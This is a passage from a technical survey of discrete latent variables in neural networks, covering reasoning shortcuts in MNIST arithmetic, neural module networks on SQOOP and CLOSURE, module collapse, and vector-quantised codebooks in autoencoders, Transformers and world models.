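Even if the data exclude every systematic misreading, a model can misread individual images without affecting the answer. If the task is to multiply the digits instead of adding them, and the encoder is shared, d × d = d² determines how each digit must be read, just as d + d = 2d did for sums. But when one image shows a 0, the product is 0 whatever the other image shows, so the model can read a 3 as an 8 in that pair without any penalty.

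Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, looked for right answers based on wrongly identified digits in models trained on arithmetic with MNIST digits, with ten runs per task. There were 94 such cases in 40,000 evaluations, all of them products with 0 as a factor. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 had the role of 0, all the errors occurred in products with 7 instead.

Some of these errors are ordinary misreadings that the zero hides. To estimate how many, Xu simulated independent errors at each model's actual error rates. This gave 6.2 hidden errors per run, compared with 9.4 in the real models, and the real number was higher in all ten runs. Training seems to make misreadings next to a 0 more common, as one would expect when nothing penalises them. The errors are rare, at about 0.2% of all evaluations, but they would carry over to another program that used the digits.

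This is a milder failure than the ones on parity or MNIST-Half. In those cases, a model misreads a digit wherever it occurs, so a few labelled images would expose the mistake. To find a misreading that happens only next to a 0, someone would have to check the digits in pairs that contain a 0.

### Labels, penalties and extra rules

A few labelled symbols can make a large difference. In an experiment in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, each image shows two different coins, and its label states whether they landed on the same side. Each of two networks should learn to recognise a different coin. The labels allow four solutions, because the networks can swap coins and can also both call heads tails. The researchers added examples in which they also labelled one of the coins, and ran 100 trials for each number of added examples.

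| Extra labelled examples | Intended solution, % of runs | Another valid solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 33 | 56 |
| 5 | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| 10 | 92 | 1 | 7 |
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

Without extra labels, a quarter of the successful runs found the intended solution, as expected if all four solutions were equally likely. Ten labels made the intended solution almost certain. They also led to a solution in most of the runs that would otherwise have found none, so they helped the network train as well as learn the intended meanings. However, two coins with two sides each are an easy case. In the poker experiment, the researchers revealed an otherwise hidden card in 10% of the examples, and four of ten runs still failed, some because the network had swapped queens and aces.

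Penalties that need no labels work against some shortcuts. In another experiment, the third image shows the sum of the first two, so the data contain no numeric labels. A model can satisfy every example by reading all digits as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. This is the only shortcut, because the reading of each digit n has to be n times the reading of 1, and reading 1 as 2 or more would mean reading 9 as at least 18, which is not a digit. An entropy term targets this mistake by penalising the network for using some digits much more than others. With a weight of 2 the network still read everything as 0, with a weight of 4 the result varied, and with a weight of 8 it consistently learned the correct digits.

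The same penalty would not prevent a model from adding 5 to every digit in the last-digit task, because that shortcut uses all ten digits equally. For the same reason, it can't stop a model from exchanging 3 and 7 in the parity task. Bortolotti and colleagues added an entropy term, image reconstruction and contrastive learning (training a network to give altered copies of an image the same output) to a concept bottleneck on parity. Concept accuracy did not improve, even with all three combined. These additions did stop the model from merging different digits into one symbol, but the symbols still did not match the right digits. Labelling some of the digits improved results on every measure.

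Additional rules can also fail because a model may satisfy a rule without learning anything from it. Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The simplest way to satisfy this rule is never to classify a rotated image as a 9. NeurASP classified 98.8% of the rotated images as something other than a 9, Semantic Loss did so for all of them, and neither recognised any 6s.

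DeepStochLog, which combines networks with probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and the matrix method 92.3%. On MNIST-Half, by contrast, NeurASP learned the digits once it had enough sums, while DeepStochLog never exceeded 1%. Only the matrix method did well on both tests. When Takemura and Inoue reversed the rule and removed the labels for 9 instead, it recognised 65.6% of the 9s.

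## Choosing among modules

Every example in MNIST addition requires the same operation, but questions about a picture require different operations in different orders, so a network that answers them has to choose which operations to run. A neural module network makes this choice explicitly. Its designers fix a set of modules, and for each question the network selects and connects some of them to compute the answer from the image.

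Take the question "How many balls are the same size as the brown cube?" about a scene from CLEVR. Its program, read from the inside out, is

count(filter[ball](same_size(filter[cube](filter[brown](scene)))))

The scene module supplies image features from a convolutional network. The two inner filters should narrow the scene down to the brown cube, same_size should switch to the other objects of that size, and the last filter should keep only the balls. A classifier then turns the output of the count module into an answer. Each module i computes

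h_i = M_i(h_x, h_left, h_right)

where h_x stands for the image features and the other two inputs are the outputs of the modules connected to it, if there are any. The choice of modules is discrete, but the outputs h_i are real-valued, as in most latent-tree models. Training compares only the final answer with the correct one, so nothing forces a module to do what its label suggests.

The program can come from outside the network. Andreas and colleagues built the first module networks in 2016 and derived the program from a conventional parse of the question. Some experiments supply the correct program even at test time. A second network, the program generator, can also learn to produce programs from questions paired with correct ones. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) notes that two systems of this kind from 2017 needed several thousand correct programs before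 they could learn from answers. Programs that a model learns from answers alone are latent in the same sense as a latent tree.

### Unseen pairs of objects

Bahdanau and colleagues tested module networks on SQOOP, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there an A to the left of a B?" about images of five letters or digits. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each character that comes first in a question is paired with only one second character during training, so the training data cover 144 questions and the test covers the other 4,896. Both characters named in the question always appear in the image, along with others that stand in the right relation to one of them, so a model has to locate both. Every version has a million training examples, so a shortage of images cannot explain a failure.

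The module networks use three modules of the same kind, one for each character and one for the relation. In the tree layout, each character module reads the image, and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the first character module passes its output to the second, which passes its output to the relation module.

The tree answered questions about unseen pairs almost perfectly, even in the hardest version. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it did well when all pairs occurred in training. When each module also received the image, the chain did about as well as generic networks, which have no modules for particular words. The best generic network was MAC, which attends to the question and the image in repeated steps. It got 13.7% of the answers wrong. FiLM, which uses the question to rescale the features of a convolutional network, got 34.7% wrong.

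The chain probably fails because its second module takes the first module's output as input. If B follows only A in training, the module for B is trained only on the output of A's module. In the tree, it reads the image directly, so the other character doesn't affect it. Dividing a network into modules therefore doesn't help by itself, and a badly connected modular network can do worse than a generic one.

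The 2021 paper *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* also found that module networks generalised better than MAC and FiLM, but it cautions that the comparison is not direct, because the module networks are given the best program. The comparison between tree and chain doesn't have this problem. A similar division of labour emerged in MAC on its own in three of 15 runs, where different steps attended to the two characters and the error rate fell to about 0.5%.

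### Learning the layout

Bahdanau and colleagues then let the network learn whether to use the tree or the chain. With only two options, it can compute the exact average over both:

P(yes) = p(tree) · P(yes | tree) + p(chain) · P(yes | chain)

The next table shows the percentage error on unseen pairs, averaged over five runs for each starting value of p(tree). In Residual modules the question word determines all the weights, while Find modules share their convolution weights and use the word to rescale features.

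| Module | p(tree) at the start | p(tree) at the end, 1 partner | Errors, 1 partner | p(tree) at the end, 18 partners | Errors, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9 | 0.59 | 4.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5 | 0.02 | 5.1 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

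A network that starts with a strong preference for the chain usually keeps it. This is probably because both layouts can fit the training questions, so switching would barely reduce the training loss. The tree's advantage appears only on pairs that the network never sees in training. Noisy gradients cannot be the reason, because the network uses the exact average. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even a starting probability of 0.1 for the tree is generous, because realistic questions allow far more than two layouts.

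Low error does not prove that a network has chosen the right structure. The Residual network that started at 0.5 got only 1.6% wrong without ever settling on a layout. A mixture can work if the tree is confident and correct, because a weight of 0.56 is then enough to outweigh the chain. If the chain is also confident but right only half the time, the average loss should be about half of −ln 0.56, or 0.29. The measured loss was 0.27.

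Learning which word each module should respond to was also difficult. With the tree layout fixed and one partner per character, the module network got 27.2% of the answers wrong on average, twice as many as MAC. A second partner per character added enough variety for the module network to learn the right assignment, and nine of its ten runs were almost perfect. Only one of ten MAC runs succeeded with two partners.

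### Known phrases in new questions

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tests models trained on CLEVR on seven new kinds of question that use the same words and kind of images. For example, CLEVR contains phrases like "the same size as the cube" and questions that compare two objects, but never combines the two in one question. The table shows percentage accuracy on three of the seven tests. NS-VQA, included for comparison, turns the image into a list of objects and runs the predicted program on it with ordinary code. Its program generator and those of the module networks were trained on correct programs for all 700,000 or so CLEVR questions.

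| Model | Program | Comparing two objects | Phrases joined by "or" | Phrases joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | none | 66.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 |
| MAC | none | 65.3 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
| NS-VQA | predicted | 96.1 | 69.5 | 33.3 |
| Tensor modules | predicted | 89.2 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| Tensor modules | supplied | 90.7 | 44.8 | 64.9 |
| Vector modules | predicted | 95.3 | 64.9 | 32.5 |
| Vector modules | supplied | 98.5 | 91.5 | 86.3 |

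On "and" questions, giving the vector modules the correct program raises their accuracy by 54 points, so most of their mistakes come from the program generator. The generator is a standard sequence-to-sequence network and has the same trouble with new combinations as the sequence models tested on SCAN, so using discrete programs isn't enough to make the whole system generalise.

The tensor modules also fail when they receive the right program. They pass on a full grid of image features, which leaves plenty of room for information that the next module has only learned to handle in familiar arrangements. Bahdanau and colleagues designed the vector modules to pass on less. For each feature, a vector module keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the image, and follow-up experiments suggest that this step is the main reason for its better generalisation. The improvement came from narrowing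 a continuous connection, without making it discrete. (Similar tensor modules had generalised perfectly on SQOOP, and the CLOSURE paper leaves that difference unexplained.)

A little extra training showed a practical weakness of discrete programs. The researchers added 36 examples of each new kind of question, oversampled them, and in one version gave the models only the answers. On comparisons, the network with vector modules rose to 98.4% and MAC only to 80.7%, but on "and" questions MAC reached 93.0% and the vector modules only 40.8%. The program generator gave the correct "and" programs such a low probability that REINFORCE never sampled one, so the generator was never rewarded for them. MAC doesn't have to find a program, so each new example gave it a useful gradient.

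### Soft choices of phrase and module

*Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) avoids this search by relaxing both the tree and the choice of module. For every stretch of words in the question, the model computes a vector for its meaning and, for each object in the image, the probability that the words refer to it. For "brown cube", the probability should be near 1 for the brown cube and near 0 for every other object.

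A longer phrase from word i to word j can split at several places k. The model tries them all and averages the resulting vectors:

h_ij = Σ_k α_k · f(h_ik, h_kj)

The weights α_k are a softmax over learned scores. Four modules then compute object probabilities for the phrase. The first keeps the objects of the left or right part, the second takes the intersection of both parts, the third takes their union, and the fourth uses image features to handle relations such as "left of". The model averages the modules' outputs with another set of softmax weights. It never selects a single tree or module, even at test time.

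Bogin and colleagues' model learns from answers, without any programs, although its object detector was trained on labelled scenes. It reached 96.1% accuracy on CLOSURE, compared with 72.4% for MAC and 71.3% for vector modules with predicted programs. Vector modules with the correct programs reached 94.4%, which is within the spread of the Bogin model's runs. One kind of CLOSURE question is ambiguous, and Bogin and colleagues scored their model, MAC and FiLM each by the reading that gave that model the higher accuracy.

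Removing parts of the model shows how little of this depends on choosing among modules. These are percentages on the development sets.

| Version | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Without intersection and union | 98.9 | 91.8 |
| Only the image module | 99.0 | 83.8 |
| Words first read in the context of the whole question | 98.9 | 87.5 |
| Phrase vectors from an LSTM instead of smaller phrases | 97.7 | 83.5 |

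The model still beats MAC by eleven points when it has only one module and so has no choice to make. Letting each word's vector include information from the whole question lowers the CLOSURE score by almost nine points on average, though results varied widely between runs. The same change made Kim's latent grammar generalise less well to new combinations of words.

The model can also do arithmetic without any modules. Bogin and colleagues trained it on expressions with up to eight numbers joined by plus and times signs, keeping the operators in three positions fixed, then tested it with those operators swapped. It scored 98.4% and a Transformer scored 2.9%, although both solve the ordinary version of the task. On expressions with ten numbers, the scores were 94.9% and 10.4%.

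Blending caused nine of 25 sampled errors on CLOSURE, in which the model spread its weight over more than one tree. For "same color as the cube", it divided its weight between splitting after "same" and splitting after "color", and the blend picked out the wrong objects. A hard choice would have avoided the blend but could still have picked the wrong split. The model is also weak at reasoning that no phrase in the question expresses. "What is the most common shape?" requires counting every shape and comparing the counts, but no smaller phrase refers to those steps. On questions that people wrote about CLEVR images, the model scored 76.2%, MAC 81.5% and NS-VQA 67.0%.

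### Specialisation and collapse

A module is reusable only if it consistently does one job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial data in which they knew the jobs. In the simplest task, the input contains two random numbers x₁ and x₂ and the label c of a rule, and the correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Mittal and colleagues compared an undivided network with three modular ones on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Each modular network had one module per rule. In the first, every module saw the whole input and learned when to contribute. In the second, the network learned how much each module should contribute based only on the rule label. In the third, each rule was assigned its own module in advance.

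Across about 20,000 trained networks, the fixed assignment usually gave the best results, on familiar data and on inputs with a wider spread or longer sequences. The learned assignments generally beat the undivided network, often by a small margin, though the undivided network was sometimes the best when there were few rules. Specialisation mattered more when there were many rules, but training was worse at producing it. The rule label helped but did not solve this problem.

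One way for specialisation to fail is *collapse*, in which some modules take over most of the work and others go unused. Mittal and colleagues measure the worst case with

collapse = 1 − R · min_m p(m)

where R is the number of modules and p(m) is module m's share of the work. Even use does not guarantee specialisation, so they also measure how much knowing the active module reveals about the rule. This measure is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between modules and rules. For four equally common rules, the two measures give these values, with 0 as the best score:

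| Assignment | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module takes two rules and another is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

A module that contributes little to the output also receives little gradient, so it can go unused. Friede and Niepert's digit categories were neglected for the same reason. Mittal and colleagues suggest remedies such as penalising uneven use, but did not test them or tune their networks.

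*Modular Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes hard routing, which selects a subset of modules, from soft routing, which weights them all. In the experiments of Mittal and colleagues, the fixed assignment is hard and the learned ones are soft. The fixed assignment did better, but because it differs from the others in both respects, this is not evidence that discrete selection itself helps. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looked for functional modules in other networks by learning masks over their weights. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), by Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, cites both studies as evidence that networks often fail to use their modules well even when they could.

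### Modules and their labels

A module can learn to do something other than what its label describes. To check "All the dogs are black" against a pair of photographs, a program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the two numbers. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the network correctly answers "false", but its find[dogs] module misses the dog that isn't black. The module has combined finding dogs with filtering by colour, so anyone who read the program would misunderstand how the network reached its answer.

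Subramanian and colleagues had experts mark the correct output of every module for 536 examples from NLVR2, a collection of sentences about photographs. They then gave each network the correct program and scored its module outputs by F1. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the object detector doesn't propose a suitable box for everything. (This score measures whether the outputs are correct, which is closer to intermediate accuracy than to a test by intervention.)

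| Network | Answers correct, % | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, without modules | 71.7 | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Count module that also handles overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained find and filter modules | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

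The flexible count module receives the image features, so it can find the right objects even if the earlier modules do not. A module that only adds up probabilities cannot do this, so training has to improve the modules before it. However, the adding module may count the same dog twice if two boxes overlap, and it will count one dog in an image with none if twenty boxes each have a probability of 5%. The third version corrects for both errors with fewer than 300 parameters.

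Hiding the other words helps because a contextual vector for "car" in "red car" may already contain the colour. In one example, the sentence was about llamas eating, and the find module detected no llamas, probably because none in the picture were eating. With the other words hidden, it detected them. Pretraining trained the find and filter modules directly on their tasks, using labelled boxes from another dataset. With both changes, F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.47 and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

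On DROP, a set of questions about text passages, training with labels for some intermediate outputs made the modules' outputs more accurate without lowering answer accuracy. Adding a catch-all module that could answer questions directly raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules' outputs less accurate.

Networks with more accurate modules did not always generalise better. In three NLVR2 tests with longer programs or new combinations of modules, the network with the least accurate module outputs tended to do best. On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than". Labels for module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. The experiment does not show whether the labels helped by making the modules do their intended jobs or simply by providing more information.

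### Fewer examples, but no choice

Modules could also reduce how much data a network needs. Suppose an input is six photographs, each from one of ten classes. The classes can be combined in a million ways, but a network that recognises each photograph separately has to learn only ten classes in each of six positions.

Boopathy and colleagues put this into a theory that treats networks as linear in their parameters. If the input has m independent dimensions, the share of the target's variation that p parameters cannot capture is

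(p + 1)^(−1/Ωᵐ)

where Ω is a constant that they estimated at 1.57. With 1,000 parameters this share is 6% for two dimensions and 89% for nine. They conclude that an undivided network needs exponentially more examples as m grows. Now suppose that the target is a sum of functions, each of which depends on only b dimensions, and that the network has matching modules. Then b replaces m in the formula. If b is 1, the share stays at about 1% however many dimensions the whole input has, and the number of examples needed no longer depends on m.

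In practice, each module has to learn which part of the input to use. On an artificial task built from sine waves, a modular network with ordinary training needed more examples than a non-modular one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore set the modules' input weights before the main training. They searched for input weights that let the modules fit the training data while keeping the other weights small, reasoning that the data are harder to fit when a module uses the wrong part of the input. This reduced the number of examples needed, but it still grew with m, contrary to the theory.

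They also tested the method on groups of six CIFAR-10 photographs, where no combination of classes in the test set occurred in training. The table compares this with the ordinary version of the task. The figures are percentages of individual photographs classified correctly, and guessing would give 10%.

| Network | Unseen combinations | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 42.56 | 42.92 |
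| Modular | 45.26 | 45.66 |
| Modular, with their method | 49.90 | 50.49 |

Every network, including the undivided one, loses less than a point of accuracy on unseen combinations. The modular networks lead because they recognise photographs better in general, not because they handle new combinations better. Some of their lead could come from sharing one set of weights across modules after the input layer, which the undivided network cannot do.

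All the modules in these networks run on every input, and a final layer combines their outputs. Any benefit from modularity therefore doesn't come from a discrete choice among modules.

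## Representations drawn from a learned codebook

Bahdanau and colleagues' vector modules generalised better than their tensor modules, probably because they passed on less information. A *codebook* limits this information further. It is a learned list of vectors, and the network replaces each vector it computes with the nearest entry on the list, which is called vector quantisation. The choice of entry is a discrete latent variable, but unlike the ten digits in ListOps, the entries have no meaning assigned in advance. Researchers also use codebooks for the reasoning steps of language models and, as in *Codebook Features* (2023), to make hidden layers easier to inspect.

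### Finding the nearest entry

The standard method comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), which presents an autoencoder called the VQ-VAE. An encoder turns the input x into a vector z. The network finds the codebook entry e closest to z and passes e to a decoder, which is trained to reconstruct x. For an image, the encoder produces a grid of vectors, and the network replaces each one with its closest codebook entry. With 512 entries and a 32 by 32 grid, the codes for a 128 by 128 pixel image take up about one forty-third as many bits as the image.

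Suppose the codebook has three entries in two dimensions: A = (1, 1), B = (4, 1) and C = (2, 4).

| Encoder output z | Squared distance to A | To B | To C | Vector passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 1.5) | 1.69 | 3.49 | 6.29 | A = (1, 1) |
| (2.4, 1.5) | 2.21 | 2.81 | 6.41 | A = (1, 1) |
| (2.6, 1.5) | 2.81 | 2.21 | 6.61 | B = (4, 1) |

Between the first two rows, z moves by 0.2 and the decoder receives the same vector. Another move of 0.2 takes z across the boundary between A and B, and the decoder's input jumps by 3. Quantisation therefore removes small disturbances well inside a region but magnifies those that cross a boundary.

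To train the encoder, van den Oord and colleagues use a form of the straight-through estimator, copying the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output. If z is (2.4, 1.5) and the copied gradient is (−2, 0), a step of size 0.1 moves z to (2.6, 1.5), and the network picks B next time. The copied gradient skips the codebook, so the entries need a loss of their own. In the notation of *Neural Language of Thought Models* (2024), the full loss is

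L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the codebook term moves the chosen entry towards z, and the commitment term keeps z close to the entry. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well. In the example, the commitment term shortens the move, so z reaches only (2.53, 1.475). The codebook term moves A to (1.28, 1.1), and A is then still closer to z than B is.

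The method has changed little since then. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same losses. It also describes an alternative to the codebook term, in which each entry is set to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. With either method, an entry that is never the nearest to an encoder output gets no update, so it can stay unused, much like the neglected digit categories in Friede and Niepert's models.

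Van den Oord and colleagues also tried a relaxation that starts with blends of codebook entries and gradually moves to single entries. The decoder learned to recover the original vector from the blend, so the network never really quantised anything. With a single entry for each vector, the VQ-VAE modelled small photographs at 4.67 bits per dimension, slightly worse than a continuous autoencoder's 4.51. The test photographs came from the same distribution as the training data.

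### Discrete messages between parts of a network

A network can keep its internal states continuous and quantise only what its parts pass to one another. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) tried this in three architectures. They quantised the sum of the messages reaching each node in a graph network, the output of attention in the last two layers of a Transformer, and what each module receives from the others in RIMs, a modular recurrent network.

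The method cuts each message into G segments, replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a shared codebook of L vectors, and joins the results. This keeps the codebook small without restricting the messages too much. For example, 30 entries and 15 segments allow 30¹⁵, or about 10²², messages.

Their theoretical argument is that a network can learn more reliably about a finite set of messages than about a continuous space of them. For each possible message, they bound the gap between its contribution to the average loss on n training examples and its contribution on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

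α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

where α is the largest possible loss. The proof only has to estimate how often each message occurs, and G ln L is the price of doing this for all Lᴳ messages at once. For continuous messages with m dimensions, the proof divides the space into small regions, and the bound for each region becomes

α √((m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n) + ςR/√n

Here R is the greatest length of a message vector, and ς reflects how much small changes within a region affect the loss. With G = 15, L = 30, m = 100, n = 10,000, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, the discrete bound is 0.05 and the continuous bound is 0.20 plus the last term.

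The theorems assume that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, so they don't predict OOD generalisation. They also hold the codebook fixed. Another theorem covers the whole loss and a learned codebook, but its bound contains Lᴳ instead of the logarithm of Lᴳ. With the sizes above, that bound would be too loose to be useful unless the network was trained on more than 10²² examples. The continuous version is even looser, but comparing two loose upper bounds doesn't show which model makes larger errors.

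The experiments test out-of-distribution generalisation. In the most detailed one, a graph network predicted how objects move in Atari games, and the test used a different starting frame and a different version of each game's environment. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the prediction was the closest match to the true next state.

| Game | Continuous messages | Discrete messages | p-value |
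|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 19.9 | 28.8 | 0.0002 |
| BankHeist | 82.2 | 84.6 | 0.00002 |
| Berzerk | 60.8 | 62.3 | 0.07 |
| Boxing | 92.3 | 95.0 | 0.69 |
| DoubleDunk | 86.8 | 87.9 | 0.04 |
| MsPacman | 20.1 | 23.3 | 0.05 |
| Pong | 14.4 | 29.7 | 0.0004 |
| SpaceInvaders | 4.6 | 8.2 | 0.01 |

The discrete version is ahead in every game, by about five points on average. Liu and colleagues count six significant improvements, but only five of the p-values are below 0.05 (the one for MsPacman is 0.052). The largest gains are in Pong and Alien, where both versions are usually wrong.

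Discrete messages also helped when scenes contained two or three objects instead of the five in training, and when colliding balls had a new size. RIMs improved on an addition task with 1,000 instead of 500 filler symbols after the numbers, and improved moderately on MNIST images at new resolutions. But quantising can also help without any shift. With eight segments, it raised a Transformer's accuracy from 76% to 88% on questions about two objects in simple images. Part of the out-of-distribution gain may therefore come from better learning in general.

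The baselines are close continuous counterparts, since quantisation is the only change to the architecture. However, quantisation also reduces the amount of information in each message, and the baselines have no comparable limit. The experiments therefore can't show whether the gains come from discreteness or from messages carrying less information. The results also depend on which part of the model is quantised. Quantising the inputs or the recurrent state of RIMs helped much less than quantising the messages, and quantising each link's state in the graph network gave significantly worse and very uneven results.

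Liu and colleagues warn that quantisation can limit what a network can compute. A follow-up, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022), keeps the segments and codebook but proposes an adaptive bottleneck. Experiments by Altabaa and colleagues (2025) provide more recent support. Discrete states beat continuous ones with the same labels, though the researchers chose the symbols by hand.

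### Image patches as codes

A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) replaced these vectors with codebook entries, or joined the two. They trained the encoder and codebook to reconstruct images without using labels, then froze the encoder and trained the Transformer to classify.

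They tested it on seven shifted versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Rendition contains art and cartoons, Sketch contains drawings, and Stylized gives photographs the texture of paintings. ObjectNet varies backgrounds and viewpoints, V2 is a newly collected test set, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and fog. Its figures are error rates, and all the others are percentages correct. The last column is a continuous control, which adds features from a convolutional network to the pixels.

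| Test set | Pixels | Codes | Codes and pixels | Continuous features and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| Rendition | 38.2 | 48.8 | 44.8 | 34.7 |
| Stylized | 10.4 | 22.2 | 19.4 | 10.5 |
| Sketch | 28.6 | 39.1 | 34.6 | 25.1 |
| ObjectNet | 28.7 | 30.3 | 30.6 | 28.4 |
| V2 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 65.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.9 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 16.0 |
| ImageNet-C (error) | 53.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 57.6 |

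Codes alone add more than ten points on Rendition, Stylized and Sketch, where texture is missing or misleading but shape still identifies the object. They do slightly worse than pixels on V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. Adding the pixels back removes these losses but reduces the gains on the first three tests by three to five points. Only the version that keeps continuous information alongside the codes beats the original model on every test in the table.

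Another experiment supports the explanation that the codes make the Transformer rely on shape. When Mao and colleagues removed the information about each patch's position, the pixel model lost 3% of its ImageNet accuracy and the combined model lost 29%. A model can recognise textures without knowing how the patches fit together. But the codes lose important details, including text, human faces and small objects, which may explain the weaker result on ImageNet-A.

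The continuous control shows that not just any extra convolutional features would have helped. Mao and colleagues describe this control as a network with the same architecture as the encoder, supplying features of the whole image. The closest continuous counterpart would instead use the encoder's own vectors for each patch, just before quantisation. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the gain comes from training the encoder to reconstruct images, rather than from quantisation.

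Adding codes helped less when the model was trained on more data. At a resolution of 384 by 384 pixels, codes raised the accuracy of a model trained on ImageNet by 7.7 points on Sketch and 3.7 on ObjectNet. For a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is about eleven times larger, the gains were 4.1 and 0.3 points. The benefit was smaller on all seven shifted tests, and adding codes lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by 1.6 points, although the paper claims an improvement on every benchmark. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the gains may not carry over to current vision models.

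### Latents arranged on a grid

A representation is *disentangled* if each latent follows one factor of the data, such as an object's colour or size. A standard variational autoencoder has trouble learning such a representation because training pushes its latents towards independent normal distributions of equal width. Their joint distribution stays the same under any rotation, so a model that stores colour and size in separate latents fits it no better than one that stores a mixture of the two in each latent.

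*Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* replaces the normal distributions over the latents with categorical ones, whose values form a grid. Rotating the grid points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) by 45 degrees moves (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71), which is not on the grid. A 90-degree rotation keeps the grid's directions, but it only swaps the latents or reverses the order of their values, so it doesn't mix the factors. The paper gives mathematical arguments and experiments in favour of the categorical version.

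*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) builds a similar grid from codebooks. Each latent dimension has its own short list of learned numbers, and the network rounds each coordinate to the nearest one. Ten dimensions with ten values each give ten billion combinations from 100 learned numbers. In an ordinary codebook, entries can lie anywhere, so neighbouring entries need not share any factor.

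Better disentanglement does not guarantee better OOD accuracy. Disentanglement scores compare the latents with the factors, whereas an OOD test might train a classifier on red squares and blue circles and then show it a red circle. Even if a grid provides a perfect code for colour and shape, the classifier can memorise the pairs it has seen instead of learning to use each factor separately. Bortolotti and colleagues' model also struggled with unseen pairs on the parity task, even after training with digit labels.

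### Predicting what an agent will see

A world model predicts what an agent will observe after each action, so the agent can plan or practise without acting in the environment. Dreamer, a series of agents by Hafner and colleagues, uses categorical latents in its world model. In 2021, Hafner and colleagues reported higher average rewards on Atari games with discrete latents than with continuous ones. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meyer, White and Machado wrote that they knew of no other direct comparison in reinforcement learning and that the reasons for the advantage were poorly understood.

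Meyer and colleagues used small grid worlds where an agent has to find its way through a gap in a wall or fetch a key to open a door. They trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained a world model on its output. The encoder came from either an ordinary autoencoder, which produced continuous vectors, or a VQ-VAE, which produced discrete codes. When the world model was small, the codes gave more accurate predictions over 30 steps, particularly for rare events such as picking up the key. The difference disappeared with larger world models. Both representations contained enough information to model the environment, but the codes made it easier to do so with few parameters.

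Meyer and colleagues next separated discreteness from the form of the code. They gave one world model the codebook vectors. They gave another, for each chosen entry, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the entry's place in the codebook. Both inputs contain the same information and can take only finitely many values, yet the lists worked far better, so having finitely many values is not enough to explain the benefit. They credit the sparse, binary form, though they did not test sparse and binary codes separately.

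One possible reason is that a vector with a single 1 lets the world model learn its own vector for each entry, through the same kind of table W that converts a digit category into a vector. The codebook's vectors are learned to help reconstruct the image, so two views that look almost alike, with and without the key, may get neighbouring vectors even though only one allows the agent to open the door. However, sparsity can't explain the gains of Liu and colleagues, because their networks passed on the codebook vectors themselves.

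Meyer and colleagues also trained agents in worlds whose layout changed every 40,000 or 100,000 steps. These agents learned their policies directly from the representations, without a world model. One group of agents used an autoencoder with sparse but continuous outputs. The table shows the average reward the agents collected per layout.

| Representation | Wall with a gap | Door and key |
|---|---|---|
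| Learned only from rewards | 28 | 14 |
| Continuous | 382 | 866 |
| Sparse and continuous | 574 | 1,033 |
| Discrete (zeros and ones) | 674 | 1,324 |

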